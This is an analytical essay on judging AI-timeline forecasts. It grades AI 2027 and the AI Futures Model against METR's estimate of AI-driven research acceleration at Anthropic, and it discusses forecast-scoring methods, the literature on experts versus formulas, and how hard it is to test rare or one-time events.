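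Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace as more data came in. A preliminary analysis in July 2026 gave about 75%, and in August they put it at 70–90%.

An average also hides which predictions failed. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI progress, objected that the 65% mostly reflected things such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that by the AI 2027 authors' own estimate, the speedup of research had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. One of the authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is relevant to whether AI is useful, but the objection is more important because faster research turns steady progress into an intelligence explosion in the scenario. The research speedup therefore deserves more weight than the value of a company's shares.

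AI's acceleration of progress soon went from the weakest item to the strongest. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's new estimates that it was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons do not use exactly the same quantity, and research may really have sped up a great deal in 2026. But part of the earlier shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, the starting point. This measure is a poor basis for precise grading because its past values can change this much.

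#### Who did the grading?

Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote the predictions, decided how each had turned out and chose how to average them. They published a spreadsheet of the results, and the first grade they gave themselves was unflattering, so there is no sign that they set out to look good. But many outcomes needed interpretation. For example, they estimated that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, but with extremely wide uncertainty.

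The qualitative predictions were easier to grade generously. The scenario predicted that coding agents in 2025 would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not think such use was especially common, but judged the spirit of the prediction correct because agents were working more autonomously. An independent grader might agree, or might count it as half right. Two or three graders with no connection to the project could mark the same list separately to show how much the results depend on who does the grading.

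Naam, an outside critic, also questions whether the time horizon is the right thing to grade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published on AI's success at the companies' own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, AI completed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements using general capability scores were 41 and 33 times longer, and those on the original AI 2027 curve were over 100 times longer. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 curve implied.

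Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 tied its curve to the kind of task METR uses and warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work. His figures therefore do not show that AI 2027 mispredicted METR's measurements. They are serious evidence against the next step in its argument, from success on tidy tasks to automated research, although METR's findings at Anthropic support that step.

### A speedup that the model gave less than 4%

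The clearest test of the AI Futures Model began on August 16, 2026, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published their updated distributions. The model estimates, among other things, how much AI is speeding up overall AI progress. Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three, gave a probability of under 4% that the speedup would be at least 1.7-fold in November.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. On November 5 they published their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They also guessed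 that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues used these two numbers to estimate a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. The simplest way to reproduce their figure is to treat the 80% as a share of the logarithm, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Under this formula, the result is sensitive to both of METR's estimates.

| Total speedup | If AI causes 50% of it | If AI causes 80% of it |
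|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.14x | 1.23x |
| 1.4x | 1.18x | 1.31x |
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.74x |
| 3x | 1.73x | 2.41x |

Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so in their model doubling labour makes progress much less than twice as fast.

#### How solid is METR's estimate?

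The main measurement that METR could publish used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. According to passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends partly on unreleased Anthropic models. Without the newest of them, Anthropic had estimated 1.7.

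The confidence interval does not account for every choice the analysts made. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two limits that METR pointed out. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

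The 80% share is even less certain. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, which removes one rival explanation. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR also had surveys in which staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but it treated these as very weak evidence.

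Readers cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed it, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that the deletions include most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR's team had some disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions but said it was hard to state exactly how large the speedup is. People are therefore scoring the simulator against an outcome that is partly another expert judgment.

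#### How strong is the refutation?

If METR's figure were exact, the result would be severe. A rival model that gave a 40% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7x would gain a factor of 10 on Kokotajlo's version. But METR might also have reported about 1.7x when the truth was lower. Suppose it had a 70% chance of reporting a figure that high if the speedup really was at least 1.7x, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The probability of the report is then

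0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.22

under Kokotajlo's version and 0.40 under the rival. The factor of 10 shrinks to 1.8. If the chance of a false high reading is only 5%, the factor is about 4. These inputs are invented, but for any plausible values the strength of the refutation depends mainly on how often METR would get such an estimate wrong in this direction.

People could also have checked many other outputs of the AI Futures Model, and nobody had announced in August that this one would be the test. If someone tested 20 independent outputs, even a perfect model would have a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of at least one landing in a 4% tail.

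That objection is weaker here than it would be for an obscure output, because how far AI speeds up AI research is the model's central subject and all its later dates depend on it. An outside group also made the estimate for its own reasons, without picking it from a list of the model's failures. Even the most aggressive of the three distributions missed, and the other two did worse. This is good but not decisive evidence that the August forecasts underestimated AI's contribution. It provides hardly any evidence about what happens once AI does the research alone.

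The error may already have existed when the forecasts came out. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, Lifland and colleagues started from a wrong estimate of the present, rather than failing to predict a sudden change between August and November. Better equations would not have fixed that estimate, because the data needed to correct it were secret.

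### Keeping only the runs that fit

For their November revision, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the existing model that matched METR's estimates. With Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 400 in 10,000 runs would have reached 1.7x.

The three-parameter model gives nine equally likely futures, three for each present uplift of 1.2x, 2x and 4x. Suppose somebody measures an uplift of at least 5x three months later. Only the three futures that started at 4x have reached 5x by then, so filtering removes the other six and moves the median date for the Automated Coder from May 2028 to September 2027. The three doubling times remain equally likely because all of them are consistent with the measurement.

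Filtering is the correct way to update if one of the model's futures is the real one, but it leaves out futures that the equations never produce. When an observation had a probability of under 4% in the model, either the model is good and the outcome was unlikely, or the model is bad. Filtering assumes that the model is good. The surviving runs may also be peculiar in ways that nobody has observed. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste in September 2026 already equals that of a median human researcher, which is one reason the filtered model gives such early dates.

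Lifland and colleagues at first required only that simulator runs show a 1.7x speedup in November, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. They then also required a 1.2x speedup in May, which gave later dates. On these figures, the excess over 1x rose from 0.2 to 0.7 between May and November, doubling about every 3.3 months. That is slower than the growth in the typical run that reached 1.7x.

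They also looked for what had gone wrong in the model, considering both different parameter values and changes to the equations. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns AI that is already close to an Automated Coder. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion, so nobody can tell which other outputs of the August model are suspect.

Since they no longer trusted the model alone, they compared it with simpler methods:

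| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| A small model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

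Davidson's result assumes that software improvements alone can produce an explosion. Several of the others leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates may be too late. Self-reports may be too high, which would make the last date too early. The agreement between the results is weaker evidence than it looks because much of the data comes from inside one company, Anthropic. If its figures are misleading, several rows are wrong together.

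All the forecasters then settled on 2027 as the likely year for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argued that people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. This criticism is about how the forecasters weighed public statements, so changing the model's equations would not address it.

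The November forecasts will resolve soon, but a single outcome will be only weak evidence for one over another. If one forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival in 2027 and another gives 45%, an arrival that year favours the first by a factor of 1.33, and no arrival favours the second by a factor of 1.38.

### The medians from April 2025 to November 2026

The dates in the AI Futures Project's published forecasts first moved later, then earlier. The milestone also changed, so not all rows of this table are comparable. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is more capable than either.

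| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
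| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April 2025, Lifland's model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028. He moved the date to 2030 in his all-things-considered forecast to allow for unknown errors in the model, and later wrote that he was glad he had. By November 2026, the unadjusted date looked more likely to be right, though neither date has arrived yet.

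The shift to later dates in 2025 came mostly from changes to the equations. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the shift back in early 2026 came from both new data and new judgments. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and recent models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's change alone brings the date 15 months closer for every ten doublings still to come.

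Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, this change makes the predicted date about six months earlier. It may have been a good judgment, but it was based on his general impression of one model, and no fixed procedure would have produced it.

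A forecaster who receives strong evidence should move a long way, so such swings in median dates are not in themselves irrational. Still, one of Lifland's revisions was large by the standard of his own earlier estimate. In August he gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. Three months later he expected the harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. If that put his chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 near 50%, the rise was one that a rational forecaster who starts at 10% should see at most one time in five. (If such a rise happened more often, and the event followed half the time, the original 10% would have been too low.) One such rise is unremarkable, but a few more would suggest that his ranges are too narrow.

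Removing known faults from a simulator need not bring its forecasts closer to what happens next. The AI Futures Model corrected the known errors of the AI 2027 timelines model and gave later dates, but its makers then moved back towards the older model's dates in response to evidence from 2026. This does not vindicate the older model, because agreeing with a newer forecast does not show that a model is accurate. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought that a slowdown in benchmark trends within a year or two was more likely than not, but progress sped up instead.

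The AI Futures Model has been revised so often that there is very little to score. The December 2025 version lasted seven and a half months, with new parameters after three. The August version, which added two methods, ran for twelve weeks before its makers started filtering its runs. Each revision was a sensible response to new information, and refusing to revise would have made the forecasts less useful to anyone planning for 2027. But a model that forecasts years ahead cannot build up a record in twelve weeks. The project keeps dated copies of its forecasts on the model's website, so anyone can still score the abandoned versions against events.

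## Whether the model adds accuracy to its makers' judgment

Even if the AI Futures Model built up a long and accurate record, its makers might have forecast just as well without it. Psychologists say a test has incremental validity if it improves on the predictions people could already make. An aptitude test that only repeats what school grades show has none, even if it predicts job performance well. Likewise, a simulator should be credited only with accuracy beyond what its makers, other forecasters or a simple trend line would have achieved without it.

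A simulator can be less accurate than its makers and still help them, provided it makes different mistakes. Suppose a forecaster's unaided dates are typically wrong by 12 months and a simulator's by 15, and neither is biased. If the errors are independent, averaging the two dates reduces the typical error to

√(12² + 15²) / 2 = 9.6 months.

If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average is typically wrong by 13.2 months, so the forecaster would do better alone. In this example, a simple average helps only if the correlation is below about 0.58. The correlation may well be higher than that for a judgment-based simulator, because the forecaster also supplies the simulator's inputs.

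### How far the forecast follows the forecaster

The three authors used the same equations, but their August 2026 median dates for the Automated Coder range from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland). A government relying on Kokotajlo's median would have had 15 months to prepare, compared with more than three years under Lifland's.

These differences are still small compared with each author's stated uncertainty. On a logarithmic scale of waiting time, the gaps between the three medians account for only about a tenth of the total variation, and the width of the individual distributions accounts for the rest. Experts who don't share a model seem to disagree more. In LEAP, a panel of experts who are regularly asked for forecasts about AI, disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal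 Expert AI Panel*). The comparison is loose, since LEAP covers many questions and far more people. Shared equations may have brought the three authors closer together, but so may working on the same team.

Lifland and Kokotajlo each use judgment twice, first to choose the model's parameters and then to adjust its output. In December 2025 the model gave a median of late 2030 with Lifland's parameters, and he moved it to mid-2032. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030. The adjustments therefore widened the gap between their forecasts by about six months, and the rest of the gap came from their choice of parameters.

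Lifland also adjusted the model's dates for two milestones in opposite directions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his January 2026 median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, while his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, was about 1.5 years earlier. He thought the model made progress from the Automated Coder to AGI too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Together the two adjustments cut the time between the medians from about six years to about three, so his forecast for that period relied on his judgment at least as much as on the model's equations.

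### Which forecast would be validated?

If people act on the adjusted forecast, that is the forecast to score. A good record would then validate Lifland and the model working together, a combination nobody else could run. It would also provide little evidence about the model's raw output, which might have been more or less accurate than the adjusted forecast.

Modellers can separate the model's accuracy from their own by recording its raw output and their adjusted forecast at every update, then scoring both on the same outcomes. If the raw output is consistently more accurate, the forecasters should stop adjusting it, as the clinicians whose overrides made their tools less accurate should have done. Judged by the November 2026 forecasts, Lifland was wrong to delay his dates for automated coding in both April and December 2025, and right to bring AGI forward. But none of these milestones has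 arrived, so this only compares older opinions with newer ones.

Some adjustments can become part of the procedure. Halstead thought the August model made very long gaps between the Automated Coder and AGI too likely. The AI Futures Project explains that he gave each run a maximum gap, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, so an eight-year gap would stay the same half the time and otherwise be cut to five years or two. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a minimum gap of six months. The numbers are judgments, but anyone can apply the same rules and score the result. He followed no rule when he lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030, so that adjustment is harder to reproduce.

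### Did modelling improve the makers' own forecasts?

Kokotajlo and Lifland were forecasting AGI before they built these models, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Modelling at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Before the AI 2027 timelines model |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | AI 2027 timelines model |
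| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | AI Futures Model |

If AI of this kind arrives before 2028, which Lifland and colleagues now think is quite possible, the first model will have made Lifland's forecast more accurate and Kokotajlo's less accurate, and the second will have made both less accurate. Kokotajlo's most accurate forecast would be the one he held before the group had a model. At the end of 2025, he noticed that his intuition gave earlier dates than the model, concluded that his intuition was probably wrong, and mostly followed the model.

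This is only weak evidence against the models, because AGI may not arrive before 2028 and the forecasters were also responding to other evidence. When Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July 2025, he cited corrections to the first model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo gave an argument from the first model as his main reason for moving to 2028, but he suspected that it convinced him only because slowing gains from larger training runs had already changed his intuitions. Forecasters cannot easily tell how much a model changed their minds, let alone whether they would have been more accurate without it.

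### Forecasts made without a simulator

Forecasters who relied less on explicit models have mostly expected AI to progress too slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. By the AI Futures Project's own grading, events had moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. It still underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

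Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, had held a 2027 median for AGI since late 2022, long before the model behind the scenario existed. The scenario may therefore have done well because he already expected AGI soon, rather than because of the model. Company leaders also did well without a published simulator, though they had inside knowledge of their own products.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solved one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast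 has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the deadline was so distant that an expert who expected the solution in the late 2030s could have given the same answer, so the score doesn't reflect how early the solution came.

The best evidence on superforecasters comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Four were about AI results, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For those four, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

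Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the group's median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. A simulator that outperforms superforecasters on AI has therefore met a low standard, because extending the trend might have outperformed them too.

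Forecasters with and without simulators disagree by about two decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP panellists forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The AI Futures Project, which uses a simulator, expects something at least as capable around 2028. But when its members started modelling, they already expected AGI much sooner than most people did, so we cannot tell from this comparison what the simulator contributed.

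### Optimism or method

When AI progress is fast, the forecasters who expected the most progress look best, whatever their reasons. Suppose that in early 2025 fast and slow progress were equally likely. An optimist with no method would have had a 50% chance of ranking near the top, while someone whose method correctly predicted the speedup would have been certain to rank there. A top ranking therefore at most doubles the odds that a forecaster has such a method, which would raise a 20% chance to no more than 33%. Twenty more questions from the same period would add little evidence, because the general pace of AI progress affects them all.

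Todd's own forecasts show how much the results depend on the period. He did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he reasonably hedged, often forecasting something halfway between the old trend and the new one. His numbers were too low because the faster trend continued, but they would have been too high if the old trend had returned.

In the 2022 tournament, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. The specialists were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all the resolved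 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

A better test of method is whether a forecaster can tell which quantities will change quickly and which slowly. In the AI 2025 survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, including both kinds of quantity. The last column of the table shows the actual change divided by the change the median respondent expected, calculated from figures in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

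| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Actual | Actual change / expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
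| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

Raising every forecast would have made those for revenue and Cybench more accurate but those for SWE-bench and public concern less accurate. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so general optimism brought no clear advantage that year. A simulator could show its value on such a list by predicting that revenue would exceed expectations while public concern barely changed. Scoring it on how well it ranks the quantities by speed of change would largely remove the effect of any overall bias towards fast or slow progress.

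The choice of which quantities to score can still determine which forecasters look right. Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI is progressing more slowly on real research tasks than on METR's tasks, so a contest scored on real research tasks would favour more cautious forecasters.

### Simple rules against experts

Older research is more encouraging for simulators. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well clinicians and formulas predicted outcomes such as success in training or relapse into crime. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such studies in 2000 and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate.

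Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a formula can predict better than experts even without the right weights. In one of his examples, a university committee's ratings of applicants correlated at only 0.19 with how professors later rated the students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the quality of the student's previous college correlated at 0.48 with those later ratings. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which factors matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. A formula fitted to an expert's own past judgments often predicts better than the expert, because it scores similar cases alike.

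In a judgment-based simulator, people supply the inputs and equations combine them, as Dawes recommended. But researchers knew his formulas worked from checking them against many similar cases, and the formulas were extremely simple. The nearest equivalent to those formulas is the three-parameter uplift model, so the full 33-parameter model should first have to outperform it.

Lifland and colleagues give two reasons for using the full model alongside simple extrapolations. It shows which settings of a simple extrapolation of research taste are plausible, and it includes the effect of automation on the pace of progress, which allows forecasts beyond the Superhuman AI Researcher. A simulator can probably add the most to these later forecasts, because past trends are a poor guide once AI does the research, but nobody can check them yet.

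Meehl did allow for overruling a formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it, because that fact is specific and its effect is obvious. Lifland's allowance for hardware automation comes fairly close to this standard, because he named a process missing from the model and could say which way it moved the date. His allowance for unknown mistakes does not, because although overlooked steps often delay projects, an unknown mistake can also make a model's dates too late, as METR's findings suggest happened in August 2026. Unknown mistakes are therefore a better reason to widen the distribution of dates than to move its median.

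Research on splitting a question into parts has had more mixed results. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported experiments in which 280 people estimated each quantity either directly or by estimating its parts and multiplying them. Splitting helped when the quantity was very large and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise it often made the estimates worse.

For example, suppose people's direct estimates of a quantity are typically wrong by a factor of 10, and the quantity is the product of four parts. If the estimate of each part is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5², or 2.25. If the errors are independent but each is typically a factor of 3.5, the product is wrong by a factor of about 12, which is worse than estimating directly. If all four estimates are 1.5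 times too high because the judge is an optimist, the product is about five times too high.

Splitting a forecast into parts therefore helps when people know the parts better than the whole. That is plausible for computing power and revenue, which companies and analysts measure, but doubtful for how quickly AI's research taste will improve once it passes the human level. Anyone who could estimate that well would already know much of the answer to the overall question.

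### Forecasting with and without the simulator

An experiment could settle whether a simulator improves near-term forecasts. An organiser would recruit forecasters and give them all the same evidence and the same amount of time. The LEAP panel would be a natural place to recruit them, because its members have already answered questions about AI speeding up AI research, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes. It would run like this:

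1. Everyone forecasts about 20 quantities that will be known within a year, such as time horizons, revenue and benchmark scores.
2. The organiser randomly assigns half of the forecasters to use the simulator. The other half get a simple trend line for each quantity, so that the comparison tests more than the benefit of seeing a number.
3. Forecasters with the simulator choose their own parameters, and the organiser records the raw output.
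4. Everyone submits a final forecast, and the organiser scores all of them when the results arrive.

Random assignment prevents the bias that arises because optimists are more likely to build simulators. The design also yields an unaided forecast, a raw simulator output and an adjusted forecast from the same person. If the raw output is more accurate than the unaided forecast but the adjusted forecast isn't, the simulator adds accuracy and its users' adjustments remove it.

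The number of people needed is manageable. Suppose forecasters' average Brier scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.02. Each group then needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 / 0.02)² = 98 people.

If scores on the unaided and final forecasts have a correlation of 0.7, using the unaided scores to correct for differences in ability halves the required sample size to about 50.

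Adding participants would not make up for having only one year of events. A simulator that moved everyone's forecasts towards faster progress would make them more accurate in a fast year like 2026 and less accurate in a slow one, so the organiser would need to repeat the experiment over several years and include quantities that the simulator predicts will lag. The experiment would also not test predictions of when superintelligence will arrive.

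Testing whether a simulator improves forecasts would be cheaper with AI forecasters than with people. A person who has used the simulator can't forget it before answering the same question again, but developers can wipe an AI forecaster's memory. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how companies give their systems snapshots of old data and rerun past questions with different information. An organiser could rerun such questions thousands of times, with and without a simulator's output, as long as the AI's training data did not include the outcomes.

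There is some reason to expect explicit analysis to help AI forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that subjective judgment matters less than he once believed, because AI has time to support almost every part of a forecast with historical frequencies and detailed analysis. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cautions that although AI matches top human forecasters on ordinary questions, nobody knows how far this extends to other kinds. A simulator might also help an AI forecaster less than it would help a person, since the AI can build its own model. A trial with AI forecasters could show which simulators are worth testing with people, but not that Lifland or Kokotajlo forecasts better with the AI Futures Model than without it.

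## Rare, one-time and conditional outcomes

Such experiments can use near-term quantities as outcomes. But AI forecasters also give probabilities for events that may be very rare, such as a disaster in a given year, or that can happen only once, such as the arrival of the Automated Coder. Many of these forecasts are also conditional, and if the condition is not met, the outcome may not test them at all.

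### How long a rare risk takes to test

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of some AI disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. Each year without a disaster multiplies the odds that the first forecaster is right, relative to the second, by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. A year with a disaster divides those odds by 5, which cancels the evidence from about 39 years without one.

To find how long it takes to separate them, add up the logarithms of these ratios. If the true risk is 5%, the evidence for the second forecaster grows each year by an average of

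0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.99) = 0.0413.

If one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an event at 1% and another puts it at 5%, telling them apart can take a lifetime or more. When the true risk is 1%, the log likelihood ratio in favor of the first forecaster grows by an average of 0.0247 a year, so it takes about 121 years to reach 3.00, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 20. When the true risk is 5%, the second forecaster reaches the same ratio in about 73 years on average. If the forecasts are instead 1 and 5 in 10,000, the wait is about 12,500 years when the lower one is right and 7,400 when the higher one is. Even these figures are optimistic for AI, because they assume that the risk stays the same throughout.

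Elections pose the same problem as disasters. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) considered a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time. This forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. The likelihood-ratio method gives 23 elections if the forecaster states a 75% probability each time. Separating two good forecasters takes far longer. If the favourite's true chance is always 89%, a forecaster who gives exactly that needs 2,588 years to reliably outperform one who gives 85%.

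Forecasting every state in a presidential election adds less evidence than it seems to, because errors in different states tend to be in the same direction. Grimmer and colleagues simulated elections in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was correct by construction, and compared it with the forecast by *The Economist*. Telling the two apart took 84 years of simulated elections using Brier scores for the states, and more than 4,000 years using the absolute error in electoral votes. The method that does better in the average state can do worse nationally, since a few large swing states decide the result. An AI simulator could similarly do well on 40 benchmarks but misjudge the one or two abilities that are holding back automated research.

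### Events that happen once

A single outcome can favour one forecaster over another, even if, as some people argue, a one-time event has no frequency and so cannot show that a probability was right or wrong. A 30% forecast is compatible with either outcome, but two forecasts can be compared by the probability each gave to what happened. Before the 2016 US presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton about a 71% chance of winning, while some other forecasters gave her 99%. Donald Trump's victory favoured FiveThirtyEight over them by 0.29 / 0.01, or 29 to 1.

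If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the outcome can favour a rival forecaster by a factor of at most 1/p. That limit is 100 for a probability of 1% and about 3.3 for 30%. One event can therefore discredit a very confident forecast, but it can't do much to separate cautious ones.

#### Which events are similar?

Forecasters often estimate the chance of an unprecedented event from the frequency of similar events, known as its reference class. The choice of class can affect the estimate more than the data do. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), collected estimates of how often nuclear reactors suffer core damage. Analysts made them all soon after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, from much the same history.

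| Reactors included | Accidents included | Core damage per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors with two types of containment | The three damaged reactors at Fukushima | 20 |
| All power reactors | 11, including several early ones | 8 |
| All power reactors | Six | 4 |
| All power reactors | Three, with Fukushima as one accident | 2 |
| US reactors at inland sites | Accidents and near misses | 1 |

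The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest. The analysts disagree about whether a reactor on the Japanese coast is relevant to one in Illinois, so counting more carefully would not resolve the difference.

AI forecasters have even less evidence to work from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. But until AGI arrives, every prediction of it whose date has passed is a failure. A forecaster who used those failures as the reference class would dismiss any new date, even in the year before AGI arrived, just as in 1970.

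#### Testing the forecaster instead
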